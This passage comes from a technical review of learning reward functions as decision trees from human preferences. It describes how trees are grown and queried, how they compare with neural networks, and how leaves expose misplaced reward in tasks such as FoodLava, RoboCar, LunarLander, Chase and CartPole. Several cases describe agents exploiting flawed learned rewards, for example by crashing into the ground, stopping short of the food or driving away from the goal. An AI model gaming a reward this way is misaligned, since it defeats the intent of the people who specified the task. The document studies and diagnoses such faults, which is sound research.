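A new trajectory that spends all 10 steps in X has a predicted return of 7.5, higher than the prediction for either recorded trajectory. An agent trained on this reward will therefore try to stay in X.

Suppose X is a corridor and Y is the room at its end. The true reward is 2.5 for each step on food along the room's far wall, and 0 elsewhere. The winner spent its four steps in the room on the food, and the loser never reached the food. Their true returns are 10 and 0, so the estimates are exactly right and the tree ranks the pair correctly. But an agent that waits in the corridor has a true return of 0.

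Part of the problem is that the tree has no leaf for the food. The predicted returns of the winner and the loser differ by $4(r_X-r_Y)$, so the preference is predicted correctly only if the reward is higher for the corridor than for the room. Avoiding this requires another split, however the credit is shared.

Giving every step an equal share causes the rest of the problem. If the food has its own leaf, its reward is 1 and the reward in the rest of the room is 0. The corridor still has a reward of 0.75, because the winner's steps there get the same share as its steps on the food. The best policy is now to stay on the food, but this earns only 0.25 more per step than waiting in the corridor. If the agent seldom finds the food during training, it may settle for waiting. The FoodLava reward learned from survey labels probably went wrong in this way.

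### Growing and pruning the tree

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage, the algorithm tries every combination of leaf, feature and threshold that would separate recorded steps, then makes the split that scores best.

Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the variation of the shares within leaves:

$$\sum_l\sum_i n_{il}\left(\frac{g_i}{T_i}-r_l\right)^2$$

This is the standard criterion for regression trees, so fast software for it already exists. In the example, the total is 5 before any split. Splitting at the door between corridor and room reduces it to 4.2, and splitting at the edge of the food reduces it to 3.75, so the algorithm separates the food first. The food split does better because only the winner went there, not because the food is good. Splitting off any other place where the winner alone had spent four steps would have reduced the total just as much.

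Bewley and colleagues replaced this criterion with the number of preferences that the tree predicts wrongly:

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\mathbb{1}\left[P(\text{preferred}\succ\text{rejected})\le\tfrac12\right]$$

The algorithm makes the split that most reduces the number of errors. A tie counts as an error, so a tree with one leaf gets the pair in the example wrong. A split at the door and a split at the food both correct it, so the criterion doesn't favour the food. Either split leaves no errors, so the tree stops growing and may never get a leaf for the food. Such a coincidence is less likely with hundreds of preferences, but the tree still makes only the distinctions needed to fit them. Bewley and colleagues also tried the Bradley–Terry loss as a criterion, but it was much slower and more prone to overfitting.

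The tree stops growing when no single split reduces the number of errors or when it has 100 leaves. Because the algorithm considers one split at a time, it can miss a region that takes two tests to define. For example, the food in FoodLava lies where both coordinates are at least 8. If neither test reduces the number of errors by itself, the algorithm doesn't try the two together. Bewley and colleagues leave criteria that account for more than one split at a time to future work.

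Pruning then merges leaves two at a time, each time removing the test that the tree can best do without, until only one leaf remains. From all the trees along the way, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest value of

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}+\alpha\times\text{number of leaves}$$

In the aircraft experiments, the penalty per leaf, α, was 0.005. If the loss is the share of preferences predicted wrongly, as in the paper's plots, each extra leaf must prevent at least 5 errors per 1,000 preferences to offset its penalty. Lower scores are better, so a tree with 12 leaves and 85 errors per 1,000, which scores 0.145, is preferred to one with 20 leaves and 60 errors, which scores 0.16.

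Smaller trees are easier to read and less likely to fit noise in the labels. But the penalty can also remove a leaf that only three or four labels support, and only that many comparisons may expose a misplaced reward. The final tree can depend heavily on α, as Bewley and Lecue sometimes found with a different loss, for which they used α = 0.01.

The algorithm repeats these steps as new labels arrive. Bewley and Lecue continued to grow and prune the same tree. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in poor early splits, so they regrew the tree from a single leaf after every new trajectory. The rules still tended to stabilise, because each new batch of labels changed the graph less than the one before.

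### Querying trajectories that look too good

An overrated trajectory does no harm to the preference loss until someone compares it with a better one. Bewley and Lecue therefore chose comparisons with an optimistic rule, which favours trajectories whose return is high or uncertain. It needs a variance $v_l$ for each leaf, which is the average squared difference between the leaf's reward and the shares of the steps in it. The optimistic return of a trajectory is

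$$u(\tau)=\sum_l n_l\,r_l+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_l n_l^2\,v_l}$$

The sum is the predicted return, the square root is its standard deviation, and λ is 2. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to the sum of its two trajectories' optimistic returns, minus a constant that gives the lowest-scoring pair a chance of zero. The rule excludes pairs that already have a label and pairs in which neither trajectory has been compared before.

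In the example with leaves X and Y, suppose the recorded trajectories also include one that waits in the corridor for 10 steps and one that spends 10 steps in the room without touching the food.

| Trajectory | True return | Predicted return | Optimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 10 | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Loser | 0 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Waits in the corridor | 0 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| Stays in the room | 0 | 3.3 | 12.8 |

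The next comparison includes the overrated corridor trajectory with a probability of about 95%. Suppose it is compared with the winner and the judge prefers the winner. The estimated returns of the winner, the loser and the corridor trajectory then become, say, 10, 0 and 0. The corridor's reward falls to 6/18, the same as the room's 4/12, so a split at the door no longer predicts any preference. With this one extra label, a tree regrown from scratch can instead split at the food, with a reward of 1 on the food and 0.23 everywhere else. This differs from the true reward only in scale and a constant, which is harmless here.

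Bewley and Lecue give two other reasons for the rule. Labels on uncertain trajectories are the most informative, and comparisons between promising trajectories train the reward function to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, which keeps the agent from stagnating at a mediocre level. A likely drawback is that a good trajectory with a confidently low prediction is rarely chosen for comparison, so the error may go uncorrected.

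The rule can choose only among recorded trajectories. If none of them shows an agent waiting in the corridor, no query can reveal that the reward function overrates the corridor. This is less of a problem when the agent and the reward function are trained together.

There is little evidence for the optimistic rule. Bewley and Lecue used it in the FoodLava run with oracle labels, where the high-reward leaf still extended below the food. They left testing the algorithm with individual components removed to future work. Bewley and colleagues dropped the rule and compared each new trajectory with random earlier ones. They found this satisfactory, but suggest that active queries might pick up distinctions their trees missed. Neither paper combined the optimistic rule with regrowing the tree from scratch, as the example does.

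### Comparison with neural networks

Bewley and Lecue learned trees in four tasks using 600 oracle labels, equivalent to about an hour of human work. Policies trained on these trees were as good as those trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. Bewley and colleagues then compared trees with neural networks on three harder tasks, in which an agent flies a simulated jet.

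- **Follow.** The agent has to turn round and fly in formation with another jet on a straight path. The true reward is a linear function of the distance between the jets, the closing speed and the difference in their upward directions.
- **Chase.** The other jet turns at random. The agent should stay 20 units away, keep it in sight and stay upright, with a penalty of 100 for each step below an altitude of 50.
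- **Land.** The agent has to approach a runway. The true reward has 15 terms, four of which are penalties that switch on when the aircraft crosses some limit.

The tree and the network could both use the same 30 features, including many that the true reward did not use. An oracle labelled 1,000 pairs from 200 trajectories, which the agent produced while the reward was still changing. The agent chose its actions by simulating ten steps ahead in a learned model of the aircraft and searching for the sequence with the highest learned reward. In Follow, an agent without such a model needed about 50,000 runs to do as well as this one did in 200. That would have taken nine hours instead of less than one, which is too long for a human judge to wait.

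To compare results across tasks, Bewley and colleagues used the oracle regret ratio:

$$\text{ORR}=\frac{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

The J values are the typical true returns of agents that plan with the true reward, plan with the learned reward, and act at random. A ratio of 0 means that the agent did as well with the learned reward as with the true one, and a ratio of 1 means that it did no better than random. For example, if planning with the true reward gives a return of −100 and acting at random gives −1,100, a ratio of 0.12 means that planning with the learned reward gives −220. The table shows the median of ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

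| Task | Neural network | Tree, split by wrong preferences | Tree, split by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The networks had the best median in every task, but the trees with the newer criterion lost at most 12% of the gap between the true reward and random behaviour. These trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read in full. They also had a better median than the trees with the variance criterion in all three tasks, though the difference in Land was small.

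A negative ratio means that the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that some learned rewards guide the agent better along the way. This is plausible for an agent that plans only ten steps ahead, because its plans can't take into account a true reward that arrives later.

The gap in median ratio between the networks and the newer trees fell from 0.12 in Follow to 0.07 in Chase and 0.04 in Land. Bewley and colleagues note that the true reward also becomes less linear in that order. A tree can only approximate a smoothly changing reward with a series of flat steps, and the agent has no incentive to improve within a step, whereas an altitude limit needs just one test. But the three tasks differ in many other ways, and Bewley and colleagues say that this possible explanation needs further experiments.

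In Follow and Land, the trees predicted the direction of the recorded preferences more accurately than the networks, but the policies trained on them were worse. The robot experiments of Tien and colleagues showed the same mismatch. Bewley and colleagues also compared all the rewards on a shared set of 200 trajectories per task, using Kendall's tau and the correlation of rewards at single steps. The newer trees generally did better than the older ones, and the networks did about as well as the newer trees or slightly better. The trajectories came from an agent that planned with the true reward, with varying amounts of care, so they are a weak test for states that the learned rewards overrate.

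Networks and trees both tolerated label errors of up to about 20%. Results barely improved beyond 1,000 preferences or 200 trajectories, and using a quarter of either amount caused no major drop for networks or trees. On most measures, the networks' lead over the trees shrank as the data got worse. Averaging over many trajectories may help the trees here, since one wrong label has only a small effect on a leaf that many trajectories visit.

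These errors were relatively mild, however, because the oracle erred with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, so most errors involved pairs with similar returns. A person who consistently values the wrong thing could mislabel pairs with very different returns. Bewley and colleagues say the next step is to run experiments with real aviation experts, who they expect will disagree with one another.

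### Learning a tree directly from comparisons

*DT-PBO* (2025) removes the stage that estimates returns. It is a method for finding a person's favourite item, such as a type of sushi, in as few comparisons as possible, and it chooses splits directly from the comparisons. For each possible split, it counts how often the preferred item falls on one side and the rejected item on the other:

$$S=\frac{|N_{\text{right}}-N_{\text{left}}|}{N}$$

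Here $N_{\text{right}}$ is the number of comparisons with the preferred item on the right of the split and the rejected one on the left, $N_{\text{left}}$ is the number with the positions reversed, and N also includes comparisons with both items on the same side. If, out of ten comparisons, six count towards $N_{\text{right}}$, one counts towards $N_{\text{left}}$ and three have both items on the same side, the score is 0.5. Once a split has separated a pair, the method ignores that pair in later splits within the branches. This leaves less data for each new split and keeps the tree small.

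*DT-PBO* fits all the leaf values jointly, choosing those that best predict the comparisons between leaves, with a penalty on large values. It also estimates the uncertainty of each value. It then queries the pair for which the expected value of the better member is highest. Like Bewley and Lecue's rule, this favours items that are promising or uncertain.

The standard tool for this problem is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is hard to interpret. On eight test functions with two to six inputs, the tree found better items than Gaussian processes on three functions, was comparable on three and did worse on two smooth ones. The tree ran 10 to 400 times faster. It correctly predicted 88.8% of preferences about sushi left out of its training data, compared with 89.5% for a Gaussian process. It can't use ties, and it performs poorly on smooth functions of more than about seven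 inputs, which would be a serious limit in a task with 30 features like the aircraft ones.

Each item belongs to exactly one leaf, so *DT-PBO* does not need to determine which part of an item led to the preference. A trajectory can pass through many leaves and lie on both sides of a split, so the score would have to be redefined for reward learning. The joint fit would be easier to adapt, by replacing an item's value with the sum of leaf rewards along a trajectory. It would not have to give every step an equal share of the credit, but in the corridor example it would still rate the corridor above the room until the tree had a separate leaf for the food.

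## How does a reward tree show where reward is misplaced?

A reward tree gives the same reward to every step in a leaf. When an agent trained on the tree behaves badly, we can therefore look up which leaf it is collecting reward from, which trajectories gave that leaf its reward, and which labels favoured those trajectories.

### FoodLava: a leaf that is too large

The FoodLava tree learned from oracle labels has nine leaves and tests only the sprite's horizontal or vertical position, so Bewley and Lecue could draw the whole reward function as nine coloured rectangles on the floor plan. Most fit the maze, with negative reward in the lava and positive reward around the food. The exception is leaf 8, which gives high reward but covers too large an area, and this made some agents stop just below the food. Bewley and Lecue could see this by overlaying the last ten trajectories of each of the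 five trained agents on the map.

A plot of predicted against true returns gave much less warning. The two were clearly positively correlated, both for the recorded trajectories and for those the new agents produced in training, though the correlation was noisier for the new agents. The noise suggests that something is slightly wrong, but it doesn't show where.

The recorded trajectories came from an agent trained on the true reward. That agent had little reason to stop just short of the food, so comparisons that would have corrected the leaf were probably rare. Bewley and Lecue did not trace this leaf to individual labels, but another experiment, in which the agent trained alongside the reward and its own mistakes entered the data, fits this explanation. Between the eighth and tenth batches of labels in one run, picked at random from five, the algorithm split a leaf, merged it again and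 split it at a different threshold. The final high-reward leaf began at x = 7.95 and y = 8.06, close to where the food begins, at 8 on both axes.

With the labels from 62 people, a single positive leaf covered the upper third of the maze. The map shows that the agents solved most of the maze and stopped once inside this leaf, although the learning curve for true return looks like a complete failure.

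Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related error mathematically. In a version of their example, reaching a goal gives a reward of 20 and returns the agent to a waiting state, where it spends an average of 98 steps without reward. To reach the goal again, it must pass through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. A full cycle takes an average of 100 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is +1 in the intermediate state and correct elsewhere. The predicted reward is then 0.21 per step for the cycle, but 1 per step for staying in the intermediate state. An agent that stays there gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

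Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of means and ends produces this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They also showed how preference learning can cause the confusion. A person who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the usual formula treats the preference as depending only on the rewards within the clips. If each clip is a single move and both start from the same state, the learned reward for a state becomes its long-term value plus a constant.

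FoodLava differs from this example in two ways. The survey participants watched whole runs, so they did not have to guess what would happen next, and the confusion probably came from how the algorithm shared credit. The sprite can also stay on the food indefinitely, so a separate leaf for the food with a higher reward would have been enough to make it the best place to stay.

### RoboCar: reward for facing away from the goal

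In RoboCar, a four-wheeled car starts in the middle of the floor, facing right, and has to reach a goal placed at random in each episode. Four obstacles stay in the same positions. The true reward at each step is −0.05 times the distance to the goal, minus 0.1 if the car touches an obstacle, plus 1 if it is within 2 units of the goal.

The tree shows why agents trained on the reward from the survey labels sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes made no move towards it, only keeping their vertical position on the map close to zero.

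| Where the car is | Learned reward |
|---|---|
| Within 1.16 units of the goal | highest |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 units from the goal | smaller but positive |
| Farther away, outside a corridor from y = −1.64 to y = 1.68 | negative |
| Farther away, inside the corridor, facing away from the goal | positive |
| Farther away, inside the corridor, not facing away | negative |

Only the first two of the five rows are sensible. "Facing away" means the goal is more than about 125 degrees from the car's direction of travel.

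To find out how these leaves affected learning, Bewley and Lecue counted the steps one agent spent in each leaf during each of its 1,000 training episodes. Multiplying each count by the leaf's reward gives that leaf's contribution to the episode's predicted return. An ordinary learning curve shows only the sum of these contributions, but plotting them separately gives a curve for each leaf.

Within 50 episodes, the agent had learned to avoid two leaves with negative reward. This limited its exploration, and it mostly settled for two leaves with moderate positive reward. It never consistently pursued the goal leaf, which had the highest reward in the tree. Visits to that leaf increased slowly, peaked at around episode 700 and then declined.

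A made-up example shows how two very different episodes can have the same predicted return.

| Leaf | Reward per step | First car: steps | First car: contribution | Second car: steps | Second car: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 1 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the goal | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the corridor | −0.5 | 60 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| In the corridor, facing away | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
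| **Total** | | 200 | **100** | 200 | **100** |

Suppose the first car is 1 unit from the goal in the first leaf, 4 in the second and 10 in the third, and touches no obstacles. Its true return is 80. If the second car stays 15 units away throughout, its true return is −150.

Bewley and Lecue found a real pair of this kind near the end of training. Episodes 950 and 975 were both in the top 10% by predicted return. In episode 950, the car collected positive reward from the two leaves around the goal. In episode 975, it stayed in one leaf for the whole episode, driving straight ahead with the goal behind it. Short text reports listing the leaves the car visited in each episode were enough to distinguish them.

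The corridor probably comes from the car's starting position. The car always starts facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach, and most successful trajectories in the data went straight ahead within a narrow strip. Staying in the strip was correlated with success, so the algorithm penalised leaving it.

The obstacles probably explain the reward for facing away from the goal. Successful cars turned away to get round them, while many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal and got stuck, which added many steps of facing the goal to trajectories that lost their comparisons. The two thresholds, −2.15 and 2.18 radians, are almost symmetrical, so Bewley and Lecue think they reflect a regular feature of the task rather than chance. A test for contact with an obstacle would have penalised the real problem directly. Bewley and Lecue do not know why the algorithm didn't choose one,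 but suggest that participants may not have penalised collisions consistently. They could not explain a further split at −0.676 radians and attribute it to a random imbalance in the data.

The recorded trajectories can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle judged pairs from the same pool and agents trained on the resulting reward did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The human labels or the survey's random choice of pairs must also have contributed. Bewley and Lecue chose pairs at random because updating the tree between responses would have been too complicated.

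### LunarLander: a reward that ignores speed

LunarLander has eight state variables, including the spacecraft's position, speed and angle. Its true reward is higher for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright, with a bonus of 100 for landing and a penalty of 100 for crashing. Bewley and Lecue trained the agent and the reward together, and one of the two researchers labelled the comparisons.

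In the first run, all 600 labels came within the first 100 episodes, and the reward then stayed fixed for another 100. The agent's predicted return rose quickly to a high level, but its true return gradually fell once the reward was fixed.

The map of the leaves showed high reward wherever the spacecraft's height was close to zero, regardless of its vertical speed. The agent could therefore collect the reward by flying into the ground, and its last trajectories kept a high downward speed throughout the descent. Labelling ended before the person could mark down enough of these crashes.

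For the second run, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of labels, 600, over 190 episodes. They collected labels every ten episodes in batches of increasing size. By their formula, only about 165 came in the first 100 episodes, so the other 435 or so could reflect what the agent did later. The new tree rewarded slow vertical movement and penalised descending faster than 0.55. The agent slowed down as it approached the ground, and its true return almost matched that of an agent trained on the true reward.

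The same problem occurred in FoodLava, and the same change fixed it. With labels only in the first 100 episodes, the high-reward leaf extended beyond the food region, and the agent sometimes stopped short of the food. With labels spread over 300 episodes, the leaf stayed within the food region, and the agent entered it reliably.

The evidence for the remedy comes from only one run of each kind per task, with a single labeller who knew the method. The second LunarLander run had only ten episodes left after the reward became fixed, compared with 100 in the first, so a slow decline would have had little time to appear. FoodLava is a better test because the agent trained for 100 episodes on the fixed reward. The change in the LunarLander tree is still informative because the second tree uses the variable that the first did not use.

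### Chase: faults without a visible failure

Bewley and colleagues examined the best of their ten trees for the Chase task. An agent that planned with this tree did slightly better than one that planned with the true reward, so its behaviour gave no reason to suspect a fault. The true reward is

$$R=-\big(|\text{distance}-20|+10\times\text{sight error}+5\times\text{roll}+100\,[\text{altitude}<50]\big)$$

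Sight error is the angle between the agent's direction and the other jet, roll is how far the aircraft tilts sideways, and the last term applies only below an altitude of 50. The tree has 17 leaves and uses all four features in broadly the right way, but it also uses some that the true reward does not. One test penalises the agent when the distance to the other jet is increasing, which may help the agent by guiding it earlier.

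The researchers plotted the tree's reward against the true reward for every step of the 200 training trajectories, giving 4,000 points if every trajectory ran for the full 20 steps. The points in each leaf lie on a horizontal line because the tree gives them all the same reward. A leaf that combines good and bad situations has a longer line than one that groups similar situations. The overall correlation was 0.903, and most leaves had short lines in about the right place, but two stood out.

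Leaf 16 has a long line, with several points where the true reward is very low. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the leaf needs another split, perhaps at an altitude of 50. Without it, a few dangerous steps may have the same learned reward as the good steps around them.

**Leaf 13** contains a single step from trajectory 77, which had the eighth-highest true return of the 200 trajectories. The leaf's reward is an equal share of that trajectory's estimated return, but at that step the other jet was more than 73 units away, which earns a low true reward. The leaf mainly affects the predicted return of trajectory 77, so the algorithm probably created it to correct some of the roughly ten comparisons involving that trajectory.

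Another fault is that the tree has no test for distances near the ideal. The ideal distance is 20, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's rules is 43.3. Unless another feature separates them, an agent that stays 20 units away and one that stays 40 units away have the same predicted return, although their true returns differ by 400 over 20 steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that there were too few preferences to reveal the difference.

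They also traced a correct part of the tree back to its labels. They isolated the top of the tree, which tests only distance and altitude, and looked at leaf 1, which covers altitudes below 50. The leaf contains 30 steps from four trajectories, and its low reward is the average share of estimated return assigned to those steps. To explain why this reward is so much lower than the neighbouring leaf's, they listed all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that visited leaf 1 and one that visited the neighbouring leaf. The oracle always preferred the trajectory that stayed out of leaf 1. Some of the preferred trajectories had low estimated returns themselves, which makes the preference more informative.

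Forty-nine out of 49 is limited support because only four trajectories ever went below the threshold, and anything else those four had in common would fit the same labels. Here the true reward confirms that altitude was the reason. The low reward evidently had the right effect, since only 8 of 500 later trajectories went below 50.

The same approach can explain the reward of a single trajectory. Trajectory 191 passed through four leaves in its 20 steps. Its reward increased over the first 16 steps as the agent approached the other jet, then fell sharply when the agent dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues turned this into a short text, resembling a computer program, that shows which tests applied at each step. They suggest that a trainee pilot could use such an explanation.

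### A procedure for checking leaves

These cases suggest a general procedure for an experimenter who knows the true reward.

1. Sort the steps of the recorded trajectories into leaves. Do the same, separately, for trajectories from agents trained on the learned reward.
2. Put the learned reward on the scale of the true one, as in the comparison of returns. Call the rescaled reward of leaf l $\hat r_l$.
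3. For each leaf, compute the average true reward $\bar R_l$ and its spread $S_l$ over the $N_l$ steps in the leaf, and count the trajectories they come from:

$$\bar R_l=\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{t\in l}R_t\qquad S_l=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{t\in l}(R_t-\bar R_l)^2}$$

4. Rank the leaves by overprediction, $\hat r_l-\bar R_l$, then by spread, and then by amount of data, with the smallest amount first.
5. Trace the leaves at the top of each ranking back to their trajectories and labels.

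The leaf errors add up to the error in the return. For a single trajectory τ,

$$\hat G(\tau)-G(\tau)=\sum_l n_l(\tau)\,\big[\hat r_l-\bar R_l(\tau)\big]$$

where $\hat G$ is the rescaled predicted return and $\bar R_l(\tau)$ is the average true reward of that trajectory's own steps in leaf l. A point in the upper left of a plot of predicted against true returns therefore breaks down exactly into contributions from leaves. A small error in a leaf where the agent spends 150 steps can matter more than a large one in a leaf it crosses in two.

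The three rankings find different faults. Suppose a tree for a maze like FoodLava includes these leaves.

| Leaf | Rescaled reward | Average true reward | Overprediction | Spread | Steps | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path towards the food | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 900 | 40 |
| Food and its surroundings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 5,000 | 60 |
| Far corner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

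The path has a high overprediction and plenty of data, which suggests a systematic error such as equal sharing of credit. The far corner resembles leaf 13 in Chase, where one trajectory determines the whole reward. The leaf around the food has no overprediction on the recorded data because 80% of its steps were on the food, so only its spread shows that it combines two kinds of step. If a trained agent spends 150 steps in this leaf without touching the food, its predicted return from the leaf is 120 and its true return is 0. The calculation is therefore worth repeating on the trained agent's own trajectories.

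For the tracing, each trajectory has an exact weight in a leaf's reward, equal to its share of the steps in that leaf:

$$w_{il}=\frac{n_{il}}{\sum_j n_{jl}}$$

Here $n_{il}$ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf l. Trajectory 77 has a weight of 1 in leaf 13. For an overrated leaf, we can list the trajectories with the largest weights and check what else they did that might have won their comparisons. We can then look for trajectories that visited the leaf without that behaviour. In RoboCar, these would be trajectories in which the car faced away from the goal and never reached it. If the data contain such trajectories but few labels for them, we can collect new comparisons that include them. If the data contain none, we have to record some first.

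The weights are exact only while the tree and the estimated returns stay the same. Each label can affect the estimated returns of many trajectories, and removing a label may lead the algorithm to choose different splits. Repairing one leaf may create a fault elsewhere, so we need to learn the tree again and repeat the check after any correction.

Neural networks have no leaves to trace, but influence functions are a partial substitute. They estimate how much each training example affects a model's error on other data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to preference labels, using a small validation set to judge the reward model. The result depends on that set, so finding the labels behind RoboCar's reward for facing away would require validation comparisons that reveal the error. The experimenter would need to suspect the error already, whereas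 a tree can show an error that nobody was looking for.

### Limits of leaf-level diagnosis

The flawed trees described here come from two papers with the same first author, and nearly all the explanations were made after the fact. Bewley and Lecue did not rebalance the RoboCar data to see whether the corridor would disappear. Bewley and colleagues did not split leaf 16 or remove leaf 13 to see whether the agent would improve. That agent already did better than one planning with the true reward, so there was little room for improvement. The repeated LunarLander and FoodLava runs come closest to a test, but they changed the timing of all the labels instead of correcting one leaf.

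The tasks are also small, with two state variables in FoodLava, eight in LunarLander and nine in RoboCar. A flat map shows the whole reward function only if the tree tests just two variables, as the first FoodLava tree does. For other trees, Bewley and Lecue projected the leaves onto two variables and, where leaves overlapped, averaged their colours, weighted by the number of samples. This averaging can hide a bad leaf with little data, so the map can't replace reading the rules.

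A readable tree also needs meaningful features. The aircraft simulator has 37 state variables, and the researchers worked with engineers to turn these and the actions into 30 features the tree could use. These included every quantity in the true reward. RoboCar's inputs likewise included the distance and direction to the goal. If the only inputs were camera images, each rule would test the brightness of a pixel, and a reader would learn very little from the rules.

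The analysts knew the true reward in all these cases, though they did not need it to find every fault. Anyone who understands the task can see that a car should not earn reward for facing away from its goal, or that a lander's speed matters. But the analysts needed the true reward to calculate the spread in leaf 16 and to know that the ideal distance in Chase is exactly 20. Neither paper tested whether someone without this knowledge would find the same faults. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* suggests that tracing could help with verification and with choosing new comparisons. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains and more scalable tree learning among the remaining work.

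More recent work looks for missing distinctions without using the true reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies, the demonstrations don't show whether the person was indifferent to the distance or wasn't paying attention to it.

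Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation from simulated robots that either optimise or ignore the feature. A language model helps restrict the search to features likely to matter. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

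Merker and colleagues' method uses demonstrations and a linear reward, so it would need changes to work with preferences and trees. A similar question could still help with Chase, where the tree has no test for distances below 43.3. An expert could say whether closer distances matter without knowing the formula for the true reward. Merker and colleagues also assume that the relevant features are already on the list, so their method would not find a feature the designers left out.

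## Can reward trees trained like neural networks reveal errors before a policy is trained?

The axis-aligned trees of Bewley and colleagues need hand-designed features, so they can't learn directly from game screens or camera images. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown, 2023, revised 2024) removes this requirement by fitting the whole tree to the preferences with gradient descent. Kalra and Brown asked whether a person could find errors in the reward by reading the tree before anyone trains a policy on it. A shorter 2022 version, *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, tested the method in two domains.

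### Soft routing

At each test in an ordinary tree, a step of the trajectory goes either left or right. In a differentiable tree, it goes partly both ways. Node i sends the input x to the left with probability

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, $w_i$ has one weight for each input, $b_i$ shifts the threshold, and β sets how sharp the decision is. This probability changes smoothly with the weights, as gradient descent requires. For game screens, the node first puts the image through a convolutional layer, which picks out small visual patterns.

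The probability $P_l(x)$ of reaching leaf l is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The learned reward is the average over all leaves:

$$\hat R(x)=\sum_l P_l(x)\,r_l$$

Kalra and Brown tried two ways of setting the leaf reward $r_l$. A *class leaf* learns a probability for each reward on a user-supplied list, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. An *interpolating leaf* needs only a minimum and a maximum, and learns a value between them. Training sums the learned reward along each trajectory and minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike Bewley's method, it does not assume that every step of a trajectory contributed equally.

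Once the tree is trained, the agent can receive either the probability-weighted average reward of all leaves or the reward of the most likely leaf alone. Suppose the top node sends a step left with probability 0.7, the lower-left node with probability 0.6, and the lower-right node with probability 0.9. The four leaves then have probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.03. If their rewards are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.5, the average is 0.49, while the most likely leaf gives 1. We can trace the 1 to two decisions, but the 0.49 depends on every node and leaf. However, the average changes gradually as the agent approaches a better region, which gives the agent a signal that it is getting closer.

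### CartPole: a wrong reward behind a good policy

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise. An oracle judged 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips from an agent that acted at random. This agent usually drops the pole long before the cart leaves the permitted range, so the clips contain little evidence that the cart's position matters.

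The tree had three nodes and four class leaves, with possible rewards of 0 and 1. Its only inputs were the cart's position and the pole's angle, so Kalra and Brown could draw each node as a heatmap, with one input on each axis and colour showing the probability of taking the left branch. If a node's output doesn't depend on position, its colours change only along the angle axis. The heatmaps showed that the tree gave high reward for small pole angles, but no node had a clear boundary at the ends of the permitted range.

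Kalra and Brown then trained policies on the tree, on a neural network trained on the same preferences, and on the true reward. The table shows the average true return over ten training runs, out of a maximum of 200.

| Reward used for training | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts at the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, average over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, likeliest leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
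| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

From normal starting positions, policies trained on the tree's reward performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. From the edge, they still balanced the pole but did not keep the cart within the range, because the learned reward did not reward doing so. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, after silent bugs in software. The learned reward is wrong, but the policy trained on it behaves well in the usual setting, so the error goes unnoticed. Michaud and colleagues had found a similar case in their grid world, where a reward for hiding goal blocks still produced good policies.

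A plot of predicted against true returns for ordinary runs would probably not have shown the error either, because the cart rarely leaves the range in those runs. The heatmaps showed it before any policy was trained. But CartPole is weak evidence for trees in particular, because with only two inputs, a plot of the neural network's reward over the same axes would probably have shown the same missing boundary.

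### Handwritten digits

The next test used grids of images. Each cell shows a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the true reward for being in that cell. The smaller grid is five cells wide, uses the digits 0 to 3, and has a tree with three nodes. The larger grid is ten cells wide, uses all ten digits, and has a tree with fifteen nodes.

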